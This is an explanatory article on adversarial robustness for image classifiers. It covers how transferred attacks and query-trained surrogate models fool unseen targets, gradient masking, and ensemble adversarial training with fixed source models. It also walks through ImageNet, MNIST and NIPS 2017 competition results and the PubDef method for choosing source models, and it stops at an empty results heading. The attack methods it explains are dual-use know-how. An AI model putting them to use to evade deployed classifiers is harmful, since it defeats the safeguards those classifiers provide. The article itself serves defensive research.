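# Ensemble adversarial training and model diversity as defenses against transferred attacks

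## What a transferred attack is and what the defender must decide

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. For example, changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice can make an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories, choose the wrong category with high confidence. In 2013, researchers described this effect in neural networks and found that an input crafted to fool one model often fools others, even models with a different design or training data. This makes transferred attacks possible, in which an attacker prepares an adversarial example on a model they control and uses it, unchanged, on a model whose inner workings they have never seen.

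Defenses against transferred attacks draw on three ideas. In ensemble adversarial training, a model's training data includes adversarial examples crafted on other models, whose weights stay fixed during training. Diversity training trains the members of an ensemble (several models whose outputs combine into one decision) to fail on different inputs, so that an altered input is less likely to fool them all. Layered safeguards place different models and filters around one system, such as a language model, so that an attack has to get past all of them.

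### The budget and the gradient

An attacker free to change anything could replace the image with a different one, so any claim of robustness needs a limit on the change. For images, the limit is usually a budget ε, the most the attacker may change any pixel. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the rule is ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where the ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel. Papers state ε on different scales. A budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files is about 0.031 on a 0-to-1 scale.

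Real attackers do not obey this rule. A malware author, for example, cares only that the altered program still works. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, accept this but defend the rule as a test, because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, warn that at ε = 16/255, a common choice in tests of transferred attacks, the noise may degrade the image so much that unrelated models err for unrelated reasons. Their main test uses 4/255.

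The simplest way to spend the budget comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Training a classifier means reducing its loss, a number that is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower that number. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

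x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L)

A toy classifier with four pixels, each between 0 and 1, computes the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 2x₄ + 0.6 and answers "cat" when the score is positive. A picture of a cat with pixels (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3) scores 0.4, which the standard logistic formula converts to a 60% probability of "cat". Lowering the score raises the loss, so the signs of the loss gradient are (−, +, −, +), opposite to those of the weights. The attacker moves each pixel by ε = 0.1 in the direction of its gradient sign, which gives (0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4). The score is now −0.4 and the probability 40%, so the classifier gets the answer wrong. Each pixel moved by only 0.1, but all four changes lowered the score, so it fell by 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1 + 2) = 0.8.

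The sum grows with the number of pixels. A 28 by 28 image has 784 pixels, so with the same average weight, a change of about 0.0005 per pixel would shift the score just as far. Goodfellow and colleagues ran the attack on a real linear classifier that told handwritten threes from sevens with a 1.6% error rate. At ε = 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%.

For a linear score one step is the best possible attack, since the gradient is the same everywhere. The loss of a neural network bends, and a direction that looks good at the starting point may be a poor one a little further on. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps. It starts from a random point within the budget, moves each pixel by a small amount α, recomputes the gradient, and pulls back any pixel that has strayed beyond ε:

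xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ)) )

Here Π stands for the pulling back, the "projection" in the name.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) shows how much the extra steps matter. Its network was trained on PGD examples from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color images in ten classes, with ε = 8 on the 255 scale. The network's clean accuracy, its accuracy on unattacked images, was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its adversarial accuracy, the accuracy on attacked images, was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. An adversarial accuracy therefore means little unless the attack and the budget are stated with it, and it is only an upper limit, because a better attack that would lower it may exist.

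### From source to target

FGSM and PGD both need the model's gradients. An attacker who cannot get them from the target can get them elsewhere, in three steps:

1. Obtain a source model for the same task, one whose weights the attacker can read. Many papers call it the surrogate.
2. Attack the source model with FGSM, PGD or one of their successors.
3. Submit the finished input to the target.

In the strict form of the attack, which *Defense That Attacks* (2025) adopts, the attacker sends no queries to the target while crafting the input.

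The simplest explanation is that models trained on similar data for the same task learn similar features. Suppose a second cat classifier uses the score x₁ − 2x₂ + 2x₃ − x₄ − 0.2. Its weights differ from the first classifier's but have the same signs. It gives the original picture 0.4 and the altered one −0.2, so the attack succeeds on a model the attacker didn't use to craft it.

Attacks lose some of their strength when they transfer, though. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, measured this on Inception v3, a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The model misclassified 22.0% of clean images. A single-step attack with ε = 16/256 raised that to 69.6% when the attacker used Inception v3's own gradients, and to 43.8% when the examples came from a sister model, Inception v4. The choice of source model can matter even more. The defended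 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 86.0% accuracy, barely below its clean figure, against PGD examples from an undefended copy of itself, but 64.2% against examples from an independently trained copy with the same defense. An attacker can seldom tell in advance how well examples from a given source will transfer, and as *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out, transferred attacks come with no guarantee of success.

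### The ladder of attackers

Attackers differ in what they can get hold of, and it helps to arrange them as a ladder.

| Attacker | What the attacker has | What can stop them, apart from a more robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Public models only | Published models for the same task | Nothing much: the work happens offline |
| Self-trained source model | Suitable training data, skill and computing power | Keeping the data private, in part |
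| Queries to the target | The target's answers to chosen inputs | Rate limits, monitoring, giving out labels without scores |
| Full access (a white-box attack) | The target's weights and gradients | Keeping the weights secret |

The lowest level of access is the easiest to get. *PUBDEF* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) builds its threat model around an attacker who may use any public model but cannot train one or run a long series of queries. Published defenses give this attacker more models to choose from. Wang and colleagues studied purifiers, components that clean an image before it reaches the classifier, and crafted examples on one purifier to use against others. At ε = 4/255, the examples succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. This figure probably overstates a real attacker's success, since source and target shared the same classifier behind the purifier, which a real attacker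 would have to guess. It still suggests that keeping a copy of a publicly known defense private may protect it less than its owner thinks.

A stronger attacker trains the source model. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026), the attacker fits a local classifier to public labeled data without contacting the target or knowing its architecture. Tramèr and colleagues assume the attacker also knows the target's architecture and training procedure, including any defense applied in training, but not the random choices made during training or the resulting weights.

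An attacker who can query the target can use its outputs in two ways. A query-based attack improves one input step by step, checking the target's output for each version. The attacker can also use the outputs as labels to train a new source model. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used the second method against digit classifiers that they had trained through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. They started with 100 images, used the target to label them, trained a source model on the labels, generated new images along the directions in which the source model's output changed fastest, and repeated the cycle. After 800 queries, the Amazon model misclassified 96.19% of the transferred examples and the Google model 88.94%. The attack used very few queries, but the targets were easy, since the Amazon model was a plain logistic regression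 and ε was a large 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale.

How much an attacker learns from a query depends on what the model returns. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks, separates interfaces that return only a label from those that return confidence scores for the top few classes or for all of them. It also describes hybrid attacks, which start from a transferred example and refine it with queries, or use queries to make the source model more like the target. A defender who tests transferred attacks and query-based attacks only separately will miss these hybrids.

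Knowledge of the defense is separate from access, so an attacker with any level of access may have it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defense is fully specified, using that knowledge and restricted only by the threat model. Carlini and colleagues regard anything less as a very weak test. They invoke Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a small secret is public. The secret must be easy to replace if it leaks, and users must not be able to extract it through queries. Model weights make a poor secret because replacing them requires retraining, and Papernot's attack shows that queries can yield a working approximation.

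### Deciding which rungs to cover

A defense against transferred attacks is a claim of robustness only against attackers with less than full access to the model. Carlini and colleagues note that robustness against attackers with full access would also cover those with less, but the reverse is not true. Before training, the defender therefore has to decide which attackers the model itself must withstand and which ones other measures will keep out.

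A defended model's accuracy can fall sharply as the attacker gains more access to it. Sitawarin and colleagues used their method, PubDef, to train a CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 96.1% and an accuracy of 88.6% under the worst of 264 transferred attacks from public models. A query-based attack that could see the model's scores cut its accuracy to 55.2% with 100 queries and to 8.8% with 1,000. PGD with full access to the model cut it to zero. The designers say they rely on other measures against query-based and full-access attacks.

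Researchers disagree about whether that is acceptable. Athalye and colleagues hold that a compelling threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and send queries. Sitawarin's group answers that full access poorly describes most real attackers, and that preparing for it lowers clean accuracy more than deployed systems can tolerate. (David Wagner is an author of both papers.) The two positions are closer than they look, because a model trained only against transferred attacks is defensible if something else stops the queries and protects the weights. Whoever deploys the model must show that these protections work.

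Each of those measures has known gaps. Attackers can recover secret weights by reverse-engineering a product that contains the model. Rate limits apply to accounts, and as Papernot and colleagues observe, colluding users can divide the queries among themselves. Monitoring works best where one failed attempt exposes the attacker, as in authentication. It does nothing when the model runs in an encrypted enclave on the attacker's own hardware, where, as Suya and colleagues point out, queries are unlimited. Defending against query-based attacks can also lower accuracy on clean inputs. When Sitawarin's group added random noise to PubDef to counter the query-based attack, the model kept 79.8% accuracy after 1,000 queries, but its accuracy on clean inputs fell to 88.9%.

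### Gradient masking

An attack that follows gradients can fail because no adversarial example lies within the budget or because the gradients point the wrong way. In the second case, called gradient masking, adversarial examples still exist within the budget but the attack misses them. A defender needs to understand this distinction before believing any test result.

Imagine an input with a single pixel, which the attacker may move by up to 8 units either way. The model chooses between two classes and errs when its loss exceeds 0.69. Its loss at various displacements runs as follows:

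| Displacement | −8 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 |

The model is wrong at +8, where the loss is 2.2, but two attacks miss this point because the loss curve at the starting point, 0, rises toward the left. FGSM jumps to −8, where the loss is only 0.1. An iterative attack that takes small steps from 0 climbs to the bump at −1 and stays there, at a loss of 0.3. Judged by these two attacks alone, the model would seem robust. An attacker can reach +8 by first taking a random step to +2, where the slope leads to it, or by using the gradient of an undefended source model, whose loss has no such bump and rises to the right. A transferred attack doesn't use the target's gradients, so masking them gives no protection against it.

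This happens in practice, even unintentionally. Tramèr and colleagues tested a version of Inception v3 trained partly on single-step adversarial examples. Its error rate was 26.6% under a single-step attack with full access to the model, and 36.3% on examples transferred from the undefended Inception v4. An attacker with no access therefore did better than one who used the model's weights for a single-step attack. When the researchers added a small random step before the full-access attack, keeping the same total budget, the error rate rose to 64.8%. Training had changed the loss around each image so that the attack used in training stopped working, but much of the weakness remained.

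Athalye and colleagues found the same fault across a whole field. Of nine defenses that a leading conference had accepted in 2018 and that claimed robustness under full access, seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of those completely and one in part. The paper lists five warning signs:

- single-step attacks beat iterative ones;
- attacks without access to the gradients beat attacks with it;
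- an unlimited budget does not bring the attacker to 100% success;
- random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Many later papers took the absence of these signs as proof that a defense was sound. Athalye and colleagues had not claimed this, and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) provides a counterexample among defenses that inject random noise into the network. Any one of the signs is reason to doubt a defense, but a defense that shows none still has to be tested against an attack designed specifically for it.

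## Training on adversarial examples from fixed models

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to a model's training data. Mądry and colleagues wrote its aim as a minimization around a maximization:

min_θ E[ max L_θ(x′) ], where the maximum covers every x′ within the budget

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause by altering a training image, and the outer minimization finds weights θ that keep this loss small on average. The inner maximum can't be computed exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with an attack. PGD approximates it well, but training with N steps takes about N times as long as ordinary training. FGSM needs only one extra gradient. Ensemble adversarial training was originally developed to fix a flaw in FGSM training.

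### How single-step training goes wrong

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, brought single-step training to ImageNet. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with adversarial versions crafted on the network as it then stood. They used a variant of FGSM called Step-LL, which pushes the image toward y_LL, the class that the model considers least likely:

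x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y_LL))

Step-LL avoids using the correct label because FGSM perturbations depend on that label so regularly that a network can learn to infer it from them. A network trained on FGSM examples classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones.

Training raised the network's accuracy under Step-LL at ε = 16 (on the 255 scale) from 29.5% to 73.9%, close to its 77.6% on clean images. Under the iterative version of the attack, accuracy was 1.5%. But Kurakin and colleagues found that iterative examples rarely transferred, and concluded that attackers without access to the weights would also have little success.

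Tramèr and colleagues showed that this conclusion was wrong and traced the error to the training objective. When FGSM stands in for the inner maximum, training only has to lower L(x_FGSM), the loss at the point where FGSM lands. A flexible enough network can do that in two ways:

- Robust minimum: L(x_FGSM) ≈ max L(x′) ≈ 0
- Degenerate minimum: L(x_FGSM) ≪ max L(x′)

At the robust minimum, no point within the budget has a high loss. The degenerate minimum is a case of gradient masking, like the one-pixel model in the previous section. The objective does not distinguish between the two. Because the same weights determine both the classifier and the attack on it, training can reduce the loss by weakening the attack. The researchers compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend.

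If adversarial training has made a model produce weak attack examples, those examples should also be weak against other models, whereas ordinary overfitting to one attack would not have this effect. The researchers found that Step-LL examples from an undefended Inception v3 gave Inception v4 an error rate of 39.2%, but examples from the adversarially trained Inception v3 gave it an error rate of only 31.1%.

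They also measured how well the single-step attack approximated the inner maximum, using the loss from a strong iterative attack in place of the true maximum. On an ordinary Inception v3, Step-LL reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss on average over 1,000 images. After single-step adversarial training, the ratio was 7%. The cosine similarity between the single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The loss had become sharply curved around the images, so the slope at an image was a poor guide to the loss further away. It had not gone flat, because the average gradient grew from 0.10 to 0.17.

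This is why the random-step attack in the previous section worked. Called R+FGSM, it leaves the curved region before it computes a gradient:

x₁ = x + α · sign(random noise)

x′ = x₁ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ L(x₁))

The noise is Gaussian, so each pixel first moves up or down by α at random. With α = ε/2 and Step-LL as the gradient step, this attack raised the adversarially trained model's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps with no random step reached only 58.3%, so a random first step helped the attacker more than a first step along the model's own gradient. On the undefended Inception v3, two gradient steps were the stronger attack, as is usual, with an error rate of 86.3% compared with 80.0% for the attack with the random step.

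Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named the sudden form of this failure "catastrophic overfitting". Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with plain FGSM and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to zero. Pan then moved in a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Robustness fell by about 70% along this path, but the training loss never varied by more than 7.5%. No barrier in the training loss separates the robust solution from the degenerate one, and once the weights have drifted to the degenerate solution,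 the loss does almost nothing to move them back.

### The training procedure

Ensemble adversarial training removes the link between the weights and the attack by crafting most of the examples on fixed models, also called static models. Since adversarial examples transfer, those from a static model are a reasonable approximation of the inner maximum for the new model. Training cannot weaken them, because the new model's weights play no part in making them. The procedure has six steps:

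1. Choose one or more static models, already trained for the same task. Tramèr and colleagues took standard ImageNet models, while later methods select them systematically.
2. Compute and store each static model's gradient for every training image. A single-step attack uses only the signs of the gradient, so one stored gradient serves for any ε.
3. For each batch, pick a source model at random from the static models and the model in training.
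4. Replace half of the images in the batch with Step-LL examples crafted on that source, keeping the correct labels.
5. Update the weights of the model in training, and return to step 3 until training converges.
6. Deploy that one model.

The "ensemble" in ensemble adversarial training is the group of models that supply training examples. The static models are not used to make predictions after training, so running the finished classifier takes no more computation than running an undefended one. A defender could combine several models trained this way, but that would be a separate defense.

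The method takes less computation per batch than ordinary single-step adversarial training if the static models' gradients are stored. With two static models, only one batch in three needs a fresh gradient for the attack. The researchers did not store the gradients. They kept all the models in memory instead, so they had to cut the batch on each machine from 32 images to 16. Training also took longer to converge. Inception v3 needed 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 for Kurakin's version, and the larger Inception ResNet v2 needed 175, up from about 160.

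### Results on ImageNet

The researchers trained three defended models on adversarial examples from fixed models. The first, an Inception v3, used examples from an undefended Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet v2. The second, also an Inception v3, used examples from those two models and an undefended Inception ResNet v2. The third, an Inception ResNet v2, used examples from undefended copies of Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2.

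They crafted the test examples on Inception v4, a 50-layer ResNet v1 and a 101-layer ResNet v2, none of which had supplied training examples, and on all three models together. They used five attack methods, some single-step and some iterative, on each of these four sources, for a total of 20 transferred attacks. Each attack used ε = 16/256 and 10,000 test images. The table gives error rates in percent.

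| Model and training | Clean images | Step-LL with full access | Worst of 20 transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3, own examples only | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inception v3, two static models | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception v3, three static models | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2, own examples only | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
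| Inception ResNet v2, two static models | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

Training on adversarial examples from fixed models lowered the worst transferred error rate from 40.8% to 34.0% or 33.4% for Inception v3, and from 34.5% to 27.0% for Inception ResNet v2. It also reduced clean accuracy by 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points. Subtracting each model's clean error gives the error added by the attack, which fell by roughly half, from 18.8 points to about 10 for Inception v3 and from 14.7 to 6.8 for Inception ResNet v2.

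A persistent attacker could do more damage than the last column suggests. The column gives the highest of 20 error rates, and the share of images misclassified under at least one of the 20 attacks can only be higher. The test sources were also close relatives of the static models (Inception v4 of Inception v3, the 101-layer ResNet v2 of the 50-layer one), and none of them had a defense. The strongest attacks in the test were plain FGSM. Iterative attacks transferred poorly, and attacking three sources at once did not help. Both results reflect the attacks of 2017. By 2020, better transfer methods had cut the accuracy of the best model here to 22%.

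### Decoupling and diversity

Using static models decouples the attack from the weights being trained and exposes the model to more varied perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues credit most of the benefit to decoupling. Adding a third static model to Inception v3's training lowered the error on the worst transferred attack by only 0.6 points, about the size of the sampling error on 10,000 images. The error under Step-LL attacks with full access to the model rose from 30.0% to 43.3%, because the share of adversarial training examples crafted on the model itself had dropped from a third to a quarter.

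The third static model increased both diversity and decoupling, so this comparison does not cleanly separate their effects. Experiments on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, separate them better. Tramèr and colleagues trained four architectures, A to D, against either one static model of the same architecture or three static models of different architectures. The table shows the worst error rate, in percent, over 12 transferred attacks with ε = 0.3. Its second column measures the fault's severity by the loss that FGSM reached after plain single-step training, as a share of the loss under a strong iterative attack.

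| Architecture | FGSM's share of the iterative loss | Own examples only | One static model | Three static models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10.8 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| B | 8 | 8.9 | 6.8 | 8.8 |
| C | 0 | 29.3 | 17.2 | 14.5 |
| D | 16 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 29.8 |

In A and C, single-step training had made FGSM almost useless, and adding one static model cut the worst error by about 40%. Two more static models brought little further improvement for A and somewhat more for C. The fault was milder in B, which randomly deletes input pixels during training and so varies the attack, and in D, whose loss is close to linear. One static model helped B only slightly and made D worse. Four small networks are limited evidence, but the benefit was largest where the fault was most severe, as the decoupling explanation predicts.

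Measurements on the ImageNet models support the same conclusion. Step-LL reached 13% of the iterative attack's loss on the Inception v3 trained with two static models and 18% on the one trained with three, compared with 7% after plain single-step training and 19% with no defense. Two gradient steps again worked better than one random step followed by one gradient step, so the gradients near the image had once more become informative. For each of 500 images, the researchers also counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations, all roughly aligned with the gradient, fooled each model. After plain single-step training, about 80% of the images had none at the larger perturbation budgets, but most of the others had at least 90 out of a possible 100. After training with two static models, only a small fraction of images had many such perturbations.

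### The generalization theorem and its premise

A defender who trains against known static models wants protection from attacks crafted on other models. Tramèr and colleagues apply a result from domain adaptation, the study of models that are trained on data from some sources and tested on data from another. Informally, a model that withstands the static attackers it trained against has bounded error against a future attacker, as long as that attacker is not "much stronger" on average.

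The formal version treats each attacker as a distribution of attacked images. Let A₁ to A_k be the training attackers, A* the future one, and N the number of training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class under consideration satisfies

|error on training attacks − error on A*| ≤ disc + 2R_N + O(√(ln(1/δ)/N))

Strictly, "error" here means average loss. R_N measures how easily models in the class can fit random labels, and it shrinks toward zero as N grows. The discrepancy, disc, does not shrink with more data. Any two models in the class agree at some rate on images attacked by A_i and at some rate on images attacked by A*. The discrepancy for A_i is the largest gap between these rates for any pair of models, and disc is the average over all the training attackers.

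The discrepancy thus measures how different the attackers are, so even a weaker attack can increase it if the attack is unfamiliar. It is small when the training attacks and the future attack rank models in roughly the same order of robustness. The bound probably guarantees nothing for large networks. If the model class is flexible enough to tell the two kinds of attacked image apart, it contains a pair of models that agree on one kind and disagree on the other, which pushes the discrepancy toward its maximum of 1. The researchers say that stronger guarantees seemed out of reach at ImageNet scale, and they rely on experiments instead. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) gives a bound for test attackers stronger than the training ones. That bound depends on how much a model's internal features vary under the training threat model.

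*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) showed that ensemble adversarial training was less robust to transferred attacks than earlier tests had suggested. The researchers trained a source model on PGD examples, with an extra penalty for differences between its scores for a clean image and the attacked version. Iterative attacks crafted on this model reduced the accuracy of the ensemble-trained Inception v3 to 47.1%, compared with the previously reported worst case of 66.6%. The researchers suspect that the source's multi-step adversarial training explains the lower accuracy, since the sources in the earlier tests had at most one- or two-step adversarial training.

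They reported 27.9% accuracy for their defense under full access, but *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reduced that to 0.1% at ε = 16/255. The transfer result still stands, because it depends only on the target's mistakes. *Defense That Attacks* later also found, across many pairs of ImageNet models, that examples from adversarially trained sources were unusually effective against adversarially trained targets. Sources with single-step training had produced weaker examples than undefended sources, so a defender who tested only single-step sources could easily have concluded that defended sources were harmless. A fair test needs at least one source with multi-step training.

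### Attackers with the weights

Ensemble adversarial training gives almost no protection against an attacker who has the model's weights and takes more than one step. Tramèr and colleagues found that models trained this way had error rates similar to those of models with plain single-step adversarial training under iterative and random-step attacks. Kannan and colleagues measured 1.3% accuracy under their strongest full-access attack, compared with 0.7% for an undefended model. In their 2020 update, Tramèr's group wrote that multi-step adversarial training, by then feasible on ImageNet, had superseded their results and was the leading approach whether or not the attacker has the weights.

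Researchers also found a repair for single-step training that needed less computation. Tramèr's group had trained on R+FGSM, and on MNIST the resulting network kept over 90% accuracy under R+FGSM but only 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD. Wong and colleagues got much better results by changing the random step. They started from a uniformly random point within the perturbation budget, took a gradient step of 1.25ε, and clipped any pixel change that exceeded ε. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the network kept 46.1% accuracy under a strong PGD attack after 12 minutes of training. Training with seven-step PGD reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, and FGSM training without a random start ended at 0%.

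Researchers disagree about why the random start works. Wong's group points out that R+FGSM with α = ε/2 leaves every pixel either unchanged or moved by the full ε, so training never covers the values in between. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that the random start helps by making the perturbation shorter on average, not by adding variety, because a straight-line approximation of the loss is more accurate over a shorter distance. That would explain why the random start helps less at larger budgets. At ε = 16/255, training with it gave 22.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD training. *SORA* (2026) sorts later fixes into families that include added randomness and adaptive step sizes.

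The remaining advantage of static models is clean accuracy. Tramèr's defended models classified 76% to 80% of clean ImageNet images correctly. Wong's ImageNet network reached 60.9% after training at ε = 2/255 and 55.5% at 4/255, even though these perturbation limits are much smaller than Tramèr's 16/256. The comparison is rough because the architectures differ, but it shows how much clean accuracy a defender may give up to resist attackers who have the weights.

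### The NIPS 2017 competition

Independent teams tested the method in Google Brain's NIPS 2017 contest. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. Attackers submitted programs that altered images without querying the defenses, and the organizers ran every attack against every defense. The perturbation budget varied at random between 4/255 and 16/255. A defense's score was its average accuracy over all the attacks.

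Tramèr's Inception ResNet v2 placed first among 70 submissions in the first development round, scoring 95.3% to the runner-up's 89.9%. The images were deliberately easy, and the model classified 97.9% of them correctly without an attack. The team then published the model, so later attackers could use its weights and defenders could build on it. The final round had 107 defenses, 156 attacks and 5,000 new images. Afterward, the organizers also computed each defense's accuracy under the attack that lowered it most.

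| Final rank | Defense | Average accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Denoising networks in front of four classifiers | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | Random resizing and padding, then the published model | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 4 | Median filter, then several adversarially trained models | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 24 | Random changes to the image, then the published model | 87.2% | 53.6% |
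| 56 | The published model alone | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The average overstates a defense's robustness because 65 of the 156 attacks tried to force one particular wrong class, which is much harder than causing any error, and these attacks rarely succeeded against unknown models. A real attacker would choose the strongest attack available. Measured against the strongest attack, the winning defense kept 11.8% accuracy, and the best of all 107 defenses kept 53.6%.

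Tramèr's group observes that defenses using ensemble adversarial training did better in the worst case than the winner, but this comparison is weak evidence for the training. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), two of the winner's four classifiers were also trained this way. The published model alone fell to 1.9%, probably to an attack that used its weights, while the same model with random changes to its input had the best worst case of all, 53.6%. Much of the gain therefore came from the random changes. Attackers had the published weights but had not seen this addition, so the 53.6% does not show how well the combination would withstand an attack designed for it.

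The contest's attack tracks provided a test of the other ensemble-trained models. Sangxia Huang, the runner-up in both tracks, crafted examples on seven models at once, including the published Inception ResNet v2, while applying small random distortions to the image. At ε = 16/255, the examples fooled the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 models, which Huang had held out, on 62.8% and 58.1% of images. Tramèr's 20 attacks had produced error rates of no more than 34.0% on the same two models.

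## Choosing which models to train against

Ensemble adversarial training works with any static models, so the defender has to choose which ones to use. Tramèr and colleagues used undefended ImageNet classifiers, and attackers later fooled the resulting models with examples crafted on adversarially trained models. Sitawarin and colleagues studied the choice in detail when designing PubDef, which trains one model on adversarial examples crafted on a few carefully selected public models.

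### The attacker and the game

PubDef's attacker knows the published attack algorithms and can use any public model for the same task, but can't train one or run a query-based attack. *Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) rules out training because suitable data may not be public or the work may cost more than the attack is worth. The paper calls this threat model weaker than the usual one for transferred attacks, in which the attacker may train a source model. It adopts the weaker model because attacks from public models are the cheapest to carry out and no measure outside the target model stops them.

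With *s* public models and *a* attack algorithms, the attacker can choose among *s* × *a* attacks. The choice can be treated as a game in which the defender's score is the model's accuracy and the attacker tries to lower it. In the first version, the defender trains a separate model against each attack and picks one, possibly at random, to classify each input.

The researchers worked through an example with four public models and PGD as the only algorithm, which gave four attacks and four specialized models. Suppose each specialized model scored 94% against its own attack and 66% against each of the other three. A defender who picked one of these models at random would average (94 + 3 × 66) / 4 = 73% against any of the four attacks. These scores are illustrative, but when the researchers solved the game with their measured scores, the best mix also gave 73.0%.

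In the second version, the defender trains one model on all the attacks:

min_θ E[ L(x) + Σᵢ πᵢ L(xᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is the version of image x that attack i produces, and πᵢ is the probability that the attacker uses that attack. With all four probabilities set to 1/4, the model's accuracy under the four attacks was 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0%. An attacker who knew these figures would choose the second attack, and the model would still be right 90.4% of the time. A single network can learn to resist all four attacks, unlike a specialized model, which does well only against its own attack.

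Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, also found little benefit in switching between models. In their game, the attacker chooses a defended or undefended source model, and the defender chooses a defended or undefended target model. Under one strong attack on ImageNet, the defender's best strategy was to use an undefended model 21.5% of the time. Always using a defended model gave an error rate of 36.41%, and the mixed strategy lowered it only to 36.07%.

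Equal probabilities may not be the best choice for the second version, and no efficient way to solve it exactly is known. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore compared several ways to weight the attacks in training. On CIFAR-10 the choice hardly mattered, and picking one attack at random for each batch worked well. On ImageNet, accuracy under the worst attack was 58.6% with random picking, 62.3% with all attacks at once, and 63.0% when attacks that had recently caused a higher loss received more weight. This explains why the paper gives PubDef's ImageNet result as 62%, 62.3% and 63.0% in different places. The figures below use 63.0% and the matching clean accuracy of 78.6%.

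### The selection rule

Training against every public model would take too much computation, so the defender needs a small set that represents the rest. The researchers considered grouping models by architecture, by training method and by the way training images are varied. They found that the training procedure mattered most, and they sorted the public models into four types:

- normal training, with no defense;
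- adversarial training with a limit on the change to any one pixel (ℓ∞);
- adversarial training with a limit on the Euclidean length of the whole change (ℓ2);
- training for robustness to corruptions such as noise and blur.

Sitawarin and colleagues then select the sources as follows:

1. Take the most robust public model of each of the three defended types, and any normally trained model.
2. Train the defended model on PGD examples from these sources.
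3. Test it against examples from every public model.
4. If another model of the same type produces much more damaging examples than the chosen one, put it in the chosen one's place.

CIFAR-10 needed no replacement, while CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet needed one each. Public ℓ2-trained models were hard to find for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so the researchers used three sources for those datasets instead of four.

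The third step matters because a robust model is not necessarily the most dangerous source. Fenaux and colleagues used examples from ten defended CIFAR-10 models, ranging from the least to the most robust, to attack other defended models. A source's robustness did not reliably predict how well its examples transferred.

### Results on 264 attacks

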